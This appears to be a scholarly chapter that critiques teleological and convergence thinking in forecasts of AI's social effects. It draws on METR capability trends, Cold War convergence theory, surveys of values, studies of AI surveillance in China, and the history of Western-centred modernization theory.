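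In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini looked for teleology in the debate over whether human-level AI will transform society. They call people who expect this "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weak position when he wrote that the change depended on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible.

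Their clearest strong case is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who starts from the steady improvement of computer chips. He admits that any single technology levels off, but argues that a new one takes over each time, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He then extends the curve back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, which he has called our "destiny", turning a trend in chips into a purpose of the universe. Fisher and Severini found an earlier version in the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

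In their view, a transformationalist has to defend three positions: machines can be intelligent in the full sense, long stretches of history are a sound basis for prediction, and technology will keep growing exponentially. A person who gave each position an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all three together only a 51% chance. The strong version requires certainty about all three.

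Fisher and Severini also criticise sceptics. They think a belief in natural limits can be as much of an assumption as a belief in endless growth. Theodore Modis, who insists that growth follows S-shaped curves, fitted one to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%. Adoption in the United States has since passed 90%.

Their claim that none of the three questions allows scientific proof goes too far, at least for short periods. Researchers can measure whether AI progress is speeding up this year. A model that writes working software will affect programmers whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

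#### Altman's *The Intelligence Age*

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024. He described how technology had taken humanity from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then the Industrial Age. He wrote that the path to the next age "is paved with compute, energy, and human will".

Like Rostow, Altman names the stages and puts the reader near the start of the next one, but he is less precise about how to recognize that stage. Rostow gave a figure, 10%, that Kuznets could check. In a passage that Fortune (2024) quoted, Altman wrote that the new age's defining characteristic would be "massive prosperity", but he gave no level of income at which the age begins. He expected that fixing the climate and founding a space colony would "eventually" become commonplace.

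His capability forecast is somewhat firmer. He thought it possible that superintelligence would arrive in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from publication would be December 2032, but "possible" and "a few" are so vague that the forecast could hardly be proved wrong before the middle of the century.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared Altman's essay with one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival firm Anthropic. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which means reading a text closely and examining what it includes, what it leaves out, and how its wording supports the writer's position. Barkett found that both men distance themselves from prophets and then prophesy, present the coming of advanced AI as the next step in history, mention risks without letting them change the forecast, and describe a future in which firms like theirs are indispensable.

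Barkett calls the second habit "teleological naturalization". The word "path", for example, implies that the destination exists before anyone decides to go there. A sequence of named ages makes advanced AI look like the next one, when it is also the product of investments that particular people chose to make.

Some of the evidence is weaker than Barkett suggests. Barkett treats "deep learning worked" as a passive construction that hides human choices, but the verb is active, and Altman describes a choice later in the same sentence when he says "we dedicated increasing resources to it". Altman also makes a conditional forecast. According to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), he warned that without enough infrastructure people would fight wars over AI and it would become "mostly a tool for rich people". His only remedy is to build more chips and power plants, and Barkett is right that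 he does not discuss building AI more slowly or under different control.

Barkett acknowledges the main limits of the analysis. Two essays are a small sample, and the analysis has no evidence about whether readers believed them and no comparison case, such as the head of a similar firm who wrote about the future without these habits. The analysis can therefore show how two influential essays work, but not that a firm's position compels its leader to write this way.

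#### Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written*

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, are blunter. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the course of civilization has "already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom, where nearly every job is automated.

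This argument begins as determinism, in which earlier causes produce later events. Its best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. Such cases show that an invention tends to come soon after its prerequisites exist, with or without a particular inventor. They provide little evidence about how societies use inventions.

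The essay extends the claim to society, arguing that "certain technological and social structures must emerge at given developmental stages". This is very close to Rostow's view, and the Americas are a poor example of it. The Aztecs had cities, armies and tax collectors, as the essay points out. But Mesoamericans had no iron, and they put wheels on small figurines but never built carts. The Inca governed perhaps ten million people without a written script. Similar states had developed with very different sets of tools, which appeared in a different order than in Europe and Asia.

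Barnett and colleagues address the strongest counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say that Americans could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were nearly as good. They think cloning would take many decades to bring any competitive advantage, so one generation without it is too short a test. Their explanation of nuclear power is plausible, and it narrows their claim to technologies that bring large, quick advantages and have no good substitute. Their argument about cloning has the same weakness as the view that breakdowns in modernization are temporary, because any ban that holds can be called a delay.

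In *Technocalvinism*, a reply written for the Cosmos Institute, Drago argues that people have steered technology before and cites renewable energy. Governments, including Germany's, subsidized solar panels when they were still expensive, which helped make them cheap. Barnett and colleagues could answer that solar power would eventually have become cheap anyway. That may be true, but if subsidies brought cheap solar power forward by twenty years, a forecaster who left out policy would have been wrong about the energy supply for those twenty years.

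#### Ladders of AI levels

Several AI developers have also published or used numbered levels. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had a scale of five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The last level, AI that can do the work of a whole organization, sounds partly like a forecast about society.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more careful ladder in *Levels of AGI* (2023). Above "no AI" they placed five levels of performance: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a virtuoso the 99th. They scored narrow and general systems separately. They used a second scale for how much autonomy people give a system, and noted that users may prefer low autonomy even when more is possible.

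A ladder of this kind is a classification, like a hurricane scale, and it does not require systems to climb at any speed. It becomes teleological when someone treats the next rung as the next period of history. Real systems also occupy several rungs at once, as Parsons's public official did with the pattern variables. A model may program at an expert level but lack the judgement to choose a good research question.

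### The reply that AI trends are measured

AI forecasters can fairly object that they have data, whereas Rostow had a story. METR times skilled people on tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks.

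Forecasts from this series have done well. By March, Cotra had concluded from a model with a horizon of about 12 hours that the January forecast was much too low. The November figure is close to the original estimate of 24 hours, though METR had changed the tasks in between, so the two are only roughly comparable.

The doubling rate also holds up under reanalysis. A pseudonymous LessWrong author, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human work time is an uneven scale of difficulty for AI models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30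 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Extending the line far ahead is riskier. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped curves to an earlier version of the data, and all four fit equally well. Under one curve, AI reaches tasks worth 125 years of human labour between mid-2031 and late 2033. Under another, it does so between mid-2028 and early 2032. These forecasts may turn out wrong, but they are not teleological, because they give dates and numbers.

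The trouble comes with what readers add to the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people who share it with the message, stated or implied, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Getting from the graph to a new age of society takes at least four steps:

1. Models complete ever longer software tasks with checkable answers.
2. They do equally well at work that is vague or hard to score.
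3. Firms and governments hand that work over to them.
4. Jobs, incomes and laws then change in one particular direction.

METR's data strongly support the first step, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above". The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times the horizon Google saw. That gap may close quickly, but a forecaster should not assume that it already has.

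METR's data provide no support for the third and fourth steps, because METR does not measure them. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 2,000 hours, about one working year, in the autumn of 2028. A researcher could predict the horizon perfectly up to that date and still not know how many people would have lost their jobs or who would have won the elections. METR (2026) had warned in January against a smaller misreading, that a model with a long horizon can work alone for that long. The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

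Modernization theorists also had reliable trends, and in 1970 they could have extrapolated Iran's literacy and urbanization well. Their mistake was to predict a form of government from those trends. Likewise, a forecaster who wants to predict bookkeepers' wages in 2030 needs separate evidence, such as how many firms let a model file their accounts without a human check, and what those firms then do with their bookkeepers.

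## Convergence: expecting one technology to produce one kind of society

Bookkeepers in Munich and Houston may soon work with the same AI model. Before dismissing a bookkeeper, a German firm must usually consult its works council, which employees elect, and give the notice the law requires. Most Texan employers can dismiss a bookkeeper without notice. Anyone forecasting how AI will affect bookkeepers has to judge whether such differences will last.

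Convergence is the expectation that societies using the same technology will come to have similar institutions and values. People use the word for claims of very different strength:

- Diffusion: the technology spreads. Firms in Munich and Houston buy the same software.
- Weak convergence: societies that use the technology face the same constraints but answer them differently. Both governments have to decide who pays when the software gets a tax return wrong, and they pass different laws.
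- Strong convergence: the societies end up with the same institutions and values. Germany and Texas adopt the same liability law and the same job protection, and their voters come to agree on what employers owe their staff.

Sales figures can establish diffusion, but they provide almost no evidence for strong convergence.

### The logic of industrialism

Four American specialists in labour relations, Clark Kerr, John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers, wrote the best-known postwar account of convergence. They thought that Marx and later writers had wrongly tied labour relations to Western capitalism, and they wanted a framework for any industrializing country. Their research project began informally in 1952 and eventually involved about 90 people. In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960) they argued that industry has a logic of its own. Goldthorpe (1992), in *The Theory of Industrialism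 and the Irish Case*, and *Convergence Theories*, an encyclopedia article, describe its main steps:

1. People in poorer countries see what industry produces, and both leaders and ordinary people want it.
2. Industrial technology keeps changing, so employers need workers with many specialized skills who can retrain and change jobs.
3. Schools and universities expand to supply those skills, and employers stop hiring by kinship, as Levy had also argued.
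4. Cities grow, and governments provide more services and administer a "web of rules" for managers and workers.
5. Every industrial country meets the same technical demands, so all of them move toward one pure industrial type.

According to Goldthorpe, the theory also implied that only a market economy with competing parties and interest groups would prove compatible with advanced industry.

How strongly the four believed in convergence is open to dispute. *Convergence Theories* points out that they never explicitly presented their book as a convergence theory. Their last chapter, "Pluralistic Industrialism", lists reasons industrial countries stay different, such as old institutions, culture and when industry arrived. But they published a reconsideration in 1975, and Boivin's review of it, *Industrialism and Industrial Man Reconsidered* (1975), lists growing similarity over the long run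 among the conclusions they still held. They did concede that some countries might never industrialize.

The evidence for convergence is stronger for some parts of society than for others. Inkeles and Sirowy compared the school systems of 73 rich and poor countries in 1983. Of 30 patterns of change, they found marked convergence in 14, moderate convergence in 4 and divergence in only 1, with the rest variable or mixed. Birth rates in industrial countries also became more alike after 1950. But for family life as a whole, Inkeles found convergence in only about half of the indicators. O'Connor found that welfare spending in rich countries grew further apart from 1960 to 1980.

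Goldthorpe tested the claim about schools and careers on Ireland, which industrialized between the 1950s and the 1970s. Ireland was a favourable case for the theory because its government acted on very similar advice, expanding secondary schooling so that industry could use talent from every class. The gap in schooling between classes narrowed a little, mainly because there were more places. Many people also moved into new kinds of jobs as farm work declined. But the chances of a worker's son relative to those of a manager's son hardly changed from one generation to the next, and the results were much the same in surveys from 1973 and 1987.

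Goldthorpe's explanation is that better-off families respond to competition by spending more on their children's education and, if that is not enough, by using contacts and property. Employers might benefit from a wider choice of talent, but convergence theory did not explain why privileged families would allow this.

Similarities between societies are also uncertain evidence for convergence theory, because the societies may have copied one another. The scientist Francis Galton raised this objection to a study of marriage customs in the 1880s. Irish officials took ideas about schooling from the World Bank and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Inkeles and Sirowy also noted that international organizations spread educational practices. Schools may therefore be similar because ministries read the same reports, not because modern industry requires schools of that kind.

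### The Soviet Union and the West

In the late 1950s many Western writers began to apply this reasoning to the Cold War. Stalin had died in 1953, and his successors had closed labour camps and allowed some criticism. *Political Power* (Brzezinski and Huntington, 1963) set out three arguments that such changes would continue. First, managers and workers in Sverdlovsk and Detroit do similar jobs, so they will develop similar outlooks and eventually similar politics. Second, a complex economy needs engineers and planners who are free to use their expertise, which limits the party's authority. Third, rising living standards make it harder for a party to justify its power by demanding sacrifice. Rostow drew the political conclusion that societies outgrow communism, which he called a "disease of the transition".

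The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen expected communist and Western economies to become more alike through changes on both sides. Tinbergen (1961), in *Do Communist and Free Economies Show a Converging Pattern?*, asked whether this was happening. Kol (1990), in *De actualiteit van de convergentietheorie*, lists the differences Tinbergen started from: the size of the public sector, firms' freedom to decide what to produce, and the extent of state planning and price control. Communist governments had given up their early belief that a socialist economy could do without management, money and interest. Western governments had taken on more tasks and were fixing some prices, for example in farming. Tinbergen concluded that the two systems were mostly moving toward each other, though later versions of the theory allowed for lasting differences.

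Tinbergen also hoped for this result. *Sometime the Twain Shall Meet*, a chapter of a book on his career, traces the theory to his case for peaceful coexistence between the two nuclear powers. There was also an economic argument. According to Rosefielde's *Convergence Theory*, economists had shown mathematically that a perfect plan and a perfect market would produce the same outcome if planners and consumers wanted the same things. On that view, the choice between them depended on which worked better in practice, and a mixture might work best.

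Brzezinski and Huntington disagreed with the convergence forecast, and remarked that most people who made it expected the other side to give in. Western writers thought the Communist Party would fade away, and communists thought capitalism would. They also offered counterexamples, such as Essen under the Nazis, which had much the same industry as Detroit but a very different political system. Poland and Hungary were less industrial than East Germany and Czechoslovakia, so by the theory they should have been more doctrinaire, but they were more moderate.

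Brzezinski and Huntington argued that politics had shaped the Soviet economy more than the economy had shaped politics. In the West, independent groups such as merchants and unions existed before or alongside industry, and wealth strengthened them. The Soviet party had destroyed such groups and built the factories itself. If Soviet citizens became rich, the party could supply the new comforts collectively and keep control. They therefore expected the two systems to evolve separately, without a drastic change in either.

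### The Soviet collapse

Brzezinski and Huntington did not expect the Soviet Union to break up, as it did in December 1991. They forecast continued party control unless a struggle over the succession caused "some unforeseeable paralysis." They were right, however, that even limited freedom of expression and travel would threaten the leadership. The party lost power within a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship.

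Believers in the logic of industrialism had a better claim to success. Goldthorpe notes that in 1964 Talcott Parsons predicted the end of state socialism. This was a bold prediction. The economist Kyn recalls that the fall of communism in 1989 surprised even most experts on the region.

Tinbergen's version did worse. In December 1989 he expected Eastern Europe to choose a democratic socialism like Sweden's, but most of the new governments sold state firms and freed prices. Britain and the United States had already spent a decade reducing the state's role. *Obiter Dicta (11)*, a Dutch column (Tromp, 1992), quotes a May 1991 interview in which Tinbergen called the rejection of totalitarian socialism the clearest form of his theory so far. That reading is too generous, because he had predicted that the two systems would approach a middle position, and instead one collapsed while the other moved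 away from the middle.

We also can't conclude from the collapse that industry was the cause, partly because the forecast itself influenced events. Zweynert's *Shestidesyatniki Economics, the Idea of Convergence, and Perestroika* traces this influence to Soviet economists of the 1960s, who studied convergence theory, often under cover of attacking it. A Soviet edition of *The New Industrial State*, in which the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that modern technology requires large organizations and planning everywhere, appeared only two years after the original. According to Zweynert, the idea of convergence inspired Gorbachev's perestroika reforms and had persuaded many Soviet economists that the free market belonged to the past. The reforms failed disastrously, and a theory whose supporters expected Soviet communism to become milder thus helped to bring about its end.

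The Soviet Union's successors provide a better test. Fifteen countries inherited the same planning system, similar factories and almost universal literacy. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became democracies and joined the European Union in 2004. Belarus, one of the more industrial republics, has had the same authoritarian president since 1994, and Turkmenistan has never held a competitive presidential election. Russia held competitive elections in the 1990s and then stopped. China industrialized faster than any of them and kept its ruling party, though it gave up most central planning. The Soviet collapse is therefore strong evidence against running an advanced economy by central command, but much weaker evidence that industrial countries become democracies.

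### Values move, but the gaps remain

Convergence theorists also expected people's values to become more alike. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker tested this in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), using three waves of the World Values Survey (1981–82, 1990–91 and 1995–98). The waves covered 65 societies with about three-quarters of the world's population. Interviewers asked people about religion, authority, trust, abortion and many other subjects.

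Inglehart and Baker summarized ten of these measures on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, trust and taking part in politics. The two scales accounted for 70% of the differences between countries on the ten measures.

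Richer societies scored higher on both scales, as modernization theory predicts. Yet countries with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still formed distinct groups after Inglehart and Baker controlled for income and the kinds of work people did. Personal belief explained little of the difference between groups. German Catholics resembled German Protestants more than they resembled Catholics elsewhere, which suggests that national schools, media and laws pass on a country's heritage. The United States was far more traditional than expected for its wealth. In Russia and several of its neighbours, people moved back toward survival values as their economies collapsed.

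Inglehart and Baker concluded that development pushes societies in a common direction along parallel paths. Inkeles had called this pattern parallel change, in which every country moves the same way and the distance between them stays the same. A forecaster who looked only at the direction of movement would mistake parallel change for strong convergence.

Their data covered less than two decades, and the gaps might have closed later, but they seem to have widened. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev compared 76 countries in surveys from 1981 to 2022 and found that values had diverged, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. Rich Western countries had moved furthest from the rest.

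The Israeli sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt proposed a rival to convergence in *Multiple Modernities* (2000). He argued that modernity began in the West but is not the same as Westernization. Its core, in his account, is the belief that people can question and remake their social order, and different movements have used that belief for different ends. Nationalists, communists and religious fundamentalists all borrowed from the Western model and rejected parts of it. On this view, Iran's Islamic republic, which modernization theorists would have had to call a relapse, is one form of modern society because it has a constitution, a history of mass parties and a program for remaking the whole population.

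Eisenstadt explains why the differences last, but his theory is hard to test. In *Multiple Modernities or Varieties of Modernity?* (2006), the sociologist Volker Schmidt objected that its supporters rarely say how large a difference must be to count as another modernity. Japan and Germany differ in religion and family life, yet both have central banks, compulsory schools and public pensions. If any difference is enough, no evidence could refute Eisenstadt's theory, just as none could refute a convergence theory that sets no deadline.

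### Does AI favour autocracy or democracy?

Some writers on AI also expect a technology to favour one kind of government. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could favour autocracy. He described democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. In the 20th century, no central office could handle all the facts about an economy, so countries that left decisions to many people and firms did better. AI can analyse enormous amounts of data in one place, and it improves with more data. A government that ignores privacy and pools the medical records of a billion people might therefore develop better medical algorithms than one that protects privacy. Harari's forecast was conditional, because he thought rules on who owns data could prevent it from coming true.

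The weak point in his argument is the quality of the data. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that people in a dictatorship hide what they think and that censors remove much of what they write. An AI system that learns from such material may confirm what the ruler already believes. Central planners had a similar problem because factory managers sent them false reports, which faster computers would not have corrected.

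Others expect AI to help democracy. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals, then used the models to predict choices the same people had not yet made. Such software might one day represent citizens on far more questions than they have time to study. But a dictator could also use it to find out which policies would cause unrest.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also process information about large numbers of people. Authoritarian states have long used censuses and surveys to learn what their subjects want. The essay's conclusion that nobody can predict AI's social consequences goes too far, because researchers have already measured some of them.

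#### Facial recognition and protest in China

The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman ran the most detailed test so far of whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), they collected almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out purchases of facial recognition. They matched these with 9,267 events of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database built from news reports.

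The economists found that local governments bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. Officials buy most where they expect trouble, which can make the cameras look useless or even harmful. To test whether the purchases worked, the economists used weather that makes protest more likely everywhere and that officials can't control. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, the same weather led to less unrest than elsewhere.

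The firms also benefited. In the two years after winning a local government contract, they produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for ordinary customers, and became more likely to export. This contradicts an old expectation that repression must stifle innovation.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond China. China had a strong police force and a party in full control before the cameras arrived. The study shows facial recognition helping that government stay in power, but it has no evidence of a democracy turning into a dictatorship. Its measure of unrest also depends on what journalists could report, so tighter local censorship might account for part of the measured fall in unrest. The cameras did not prevent the protests against Covid restrictions that broke out in many Chinese cities in November 2022, after the study's data ended.

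The same technology is common in democracies. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), the political scientist Steven Feldstein counted AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. This gap mostly reflects wealth, but it shows that buying the equipment doesn't make a country autocratic. A second study by Beraja and colleagues, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import facial recognition from China, above all in years of unrest. Together, the studies suggest that AI surveillance strengthens rulers who already want to suppress protest and face few legal limits. If so, its spread would make countries' political systems more different.

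### Competition as a reason to converge

Kerr and colleagues never fully explained what would happen to a country that ignored the logic of industrialism. The political scientist Allan Dafoe supplied an answer in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Some technologies, and some ways of organizing people to use them, bring military or economic power. States that adopt them gain on their rivals, and states that refuse must eventually copy them, submit or decline. People still make choices from day to day, but competition removes many of them in the long run. Dafoe therefore thinks determinism best explains change at large scales and over long periods, while studies of a single invention usually find people shaping it. Writers who fear gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less, point to similar competitive pressure.

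Japan shows how strong this pressure can be, but also its limits. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese leaders concluded that they had to modernize or risk losing their independence. By 1873 a new government had introduced compulsory schooling and conscription, and it soon abolished the privileges of the samurai, the old warrior class. But its constitution of 1889 drew on Prussia's and left the armed forces answerable to the emperor. Britain and France were at least as powerful and had parliamentary governments, so a country facing this competition could still choose among several forms of government.

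AI offers an early test of Dafoe's argument. If he is right, governments should become alike first where rivals can punish them for holding back, and should differ longest where the cost of being different is small. Their laws so far differ a great deal:

| Place | Main national or EU rules | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Sorts uses by risk, with heavy fines. Bans some uses, such as reading employees' emotions at work, with exceptions for medicine and safety. |
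| China | Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Public services must uphold "core socialist values". Those that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Sets duties for high-impact systems, with small fines. |
| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025 | Asks firms to cooperate with the government, without penalties. |
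| United States | No general federal law | Relies on older laws and on the states. |

Japan and South Korea are both rich democracies and American allies, and they face the same competitors, but they made different choices about penalties. Police practice varies too. London's police scan crowds with live facial recognition, while EU law bans most such scanning, except in cases such as terrorist threats and searches for missing people. Countries also differ in how much people and firms use AI, though the usual measures of this have problems.

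Two facts about the European law fit Dafoe's argument well. The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, where falling behind could do the most harm. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because it worried about European firms' competitiveness.

But the EU, China and South Korea all require labels on at least some AI-generated content. All three face the problem that people can no longer reliably recognize a fake video, but Galton's objection applies here too, because Korean legislators studied the European law while writing their own. Companies that sell in Europe also sometimes apply its rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. Convergence of this kind comes from the size of the European market and would weaken if that market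 mattered less.

Most of these laws are only a few years old, so their differences can't refute a claim about the long run, but they do count against any forecast that AI will quickly produce one kind of government. A forecaster who thinks competition will remove the differences could predict which rule will go and by when, for example that the EU will drop its ban on using AI to read employees' emotions by 2035. That ban is a hard case for the theory because Europe probably loses very little by keeping it.

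## Western baselines: measuring every society by its distance from a few

Convergence theorists had to say what societies were converging on, and most described something close to the United States. Using a Western baseline means treating a few Western societies as the standard for describing, measuring and predicting all the others.

A forecaster can take categories, data or an assumed endpoint from the West. Suppose researchers want to know how AI will affect offices in Nairobi. If they sort the staff by American job titles, their categories are Western, even when all their data come from Kenya. If they study offices in Ohio and assume the results carry over, their data are Western. If they expect Nairobi's offices to end up organized like Ohio's, their endpoint is Western. More fieldwork in Nairobi would fix the shortage of data but not the job titles, because interviewers can get an answer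 to every question while using titles that don't fit the work.

### Lerner's surveys

Daniel Lerner's *The Passing of Traditional Society* (1958) took its categories, its end point for modernization and most of its evidence about the sequence of change from the West. According to *Modernizing the Arab Mind*, a conference paper on the book's origins, the research began as a study by Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research of the Middle Eastern broadcasts of the Voice of America, the US government's foreign radio service. Interviewers worked in Turkey, Lebanon, Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Iran in 1950 and 1951. Adalet, who read the surviving Turkish questionnaires, reports in *Questions of Modernization* (2015) that the Turkish survey consisted of 300 interviews of 117 questions each.

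Lerner's central measure was empathy, or how well people could imagine being someone else. E-International Relations' *Review* of Adalet's later book lists some of the roles respondents had to imagine: editing a newspaper, running a radio station, heading a government, living in another country. People who could say what they would do counted as empathic.

Lerner then combined empathy with literacy, city life and use of the mass media. A modern person had all four and a traditional person had none. He placed three "transitional" types between them. The first lacked only literacy, the second lacked literacy and lived outside the city, and the third had only empathy. Four attributes can combine in sixteen ways, but Lerner's scheme included only five. It left out, for example, a villager who read the newspaper every day but lacked empathy in Lerner's sense.

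The book opens in Balgat, a village five miles south of Ankara. In *The Grocer and the Chief*, a magazine version of the chapter, Lerner (1955) treated the village's recent history as a miniature of the region's. In 1950 a young Turkish interviewer, Tosun B., took about two hours to get there because there was hardly a road. He interviewed five villagers. When he asked what they would do as president of Turkey, the shepherd was horrified. The Chief, a 63-year-old landowner, replied that he could hardly manage a village. The Grocer said he would build roads so that villagers could see the world. He was also the only one willing to live abroad, and he chose America.

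Lerner visited Balgat himself in 1954. It now had electricity and an hourly bus to Ankara. The village had grown from fifty houses to more than five hundred, and it had over a hundred radios besides the Chief's, which had once been the only one. Of 29 men at the coffee house, four still farmed. Most of the others worked in Ankara's factories and on its building sites, where a day's work paid five lira, compared with two on a farm. The Grocer had died, and one villager remembered him as "a prophet".

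Lerner saw a modern type of person replacing a traditional one, but his evidence fits other explanations at least as well. A newly elected party had built the road, and the growing capital was about to absorb the village of Balgat. Villagers did not need a new personality to prefer five lira to two. The Chief, Lerner's model of traditional man, had bought the first radio, voted for the opposition and sold or rented out most of his land. One of his sons ran a grocery lined with tins, much like the one the Grocer had admired in a film. Lerner noticed the irony but kept his categories. He also thought that Balgat showed what modernization meant to people in "underdeveloped lands everywhere", but a village so close to a capital was weak evidence for that claim.

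The villagers' politics also impressed him, and he wrote in his notebook that they had "learned the basic lesson of democratic politics". In 1960 the army overthrew the government the villagers had been praising, and the following year it had the prime minister hanged.

### Late, never different

Lerner expected urban growth to bring literacy, literacy to bring mass media, and mass media to bring political participation. He relied partly on correlations between countries and believed that the "components and sequences" of the Western route applied everywhere. Wilkins (2010), in *Considering "Traditional Society" in the Middle East*, quotes his clearest statement of where he thought that route led: "What America is... the modernizing Middle East seeks to become."

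If every society is assumed to modernize along the same route, differences between societies can only be classified as delays or wrong turns. Lerner's chapter titles describe Turkey as moving "Toward the Future", Egypt as caught in "The Vicious Circle" and Syria as subject to "The Lures of Extremism". In Egypt, President Nasser used radio to reach millions of people who could not read. This could be called a new kind of mass politics, in which broadcasting served many of the purposes that newspapers and parties had served in Europe, but under Lerner's sequence it was modernization in the wrong order.

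When countries failed to follow the sequence, Lerner explained it with a "Want-Get ratio", which he described in his part of the encyclopedia entry he wrote with colleagues. Frustration rises, he argued, when people's wants grow faster than what they can obtain. A radio can raise a villager's wants within weeks, but a factory takes years to build. This is a sensible explanation of some unrest, but Lerner also wrote that people who moved to the cities and stayed poor "lack a sufficient dose of empathy". He thus treated the failure of his forecast as a sign of how much modernity people still needed.

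Bendix, who criticized Lerner by name, objected to calling such societies "transitional" when their future might closely resemble their present. He argued that modernization might never lead to modernity, and that the disruption of old ways could last and deserve study. He also asked which model a forecaster should use, since Russia, Japan, Western Europe and the United States had all changed in different ways.

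Lerner conceded in the encyclopedia that institutions cannot simply move from one country to another and that people must adapt them. That allows societies to take different routes, but his goal was still the "participant society" whose crude model he found in the 20th-century West.

### Tradition as whatever is left over

In *Tradition and Modernity* (1967), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield attacked the idea that tradition and modernity are opposites. Drawing largely on India, he listed seven fallacies, including the assumptions that traditional societies had been static, that each had one consistent set of values, and that new institutions must displace old ones. *The Modernity of Tradition*, published the same year by Lloyd and Susanne Rudolph, similarly argued that Indians had adapted traditional institutions to modern purposes. For example, members of a caste formed associations that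 spanned many villages, opened schools, and bargained with political parties over their members' votes. A two-column list of traditional and modern traits would separate caste from party bargaining, but these associations combined them.

Tipps (1973), in *Modernization Theory and the Comparative Study of Societies*, explained how such mistakes arise. Theorists first described modern society and then called everything else traditional, so "tradition" was a residual category not based on observation. They grouped empires, kingdoms and tribes together because none was industrial. Traditional societies looked changeless because the theorists counted only change in the Western direction. The category also hid the differences that matter most for a forecast, such as those Levy himself had used to explain why the economies of China and Japan took different courses. Colonies fitted neither category,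 since their rulers had imposed modern institutions on older ones by force.

Bendix made the same complaint in *Tradition and Modernity Reconsidered* (1967), where he wrote of "the Procrustes bed of the European experience". He proposed comparing "advanced" with "follower" societies instead. Once England had industrialized and France had had its revolution, every other country had to respond to them, so none could repeat what they had done. Governments in follower societies can also adopt modern medicine or universal suffrage without the rest. A society's position can change, as England's did after it had followed Holland and Sweden in making cannon.

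Theorists observed the American end of the scale no more carefully. Tipps argued that they had idealized the United States as prosperous, stable and democratic, and treated its social problems as aberrations. Lerner's encyclopedia entry supports the charge. He admitted that no country yet had a perfect participant society, but he dismissed tax-cheating in the United States and black markets in Britain as "skin rashes". As late as 1964, fewer than 7% of eligible Black adults in Mississippi had registered to vote. Lerner would probably not have called a Middle Eastern province with such low registration a participant society.

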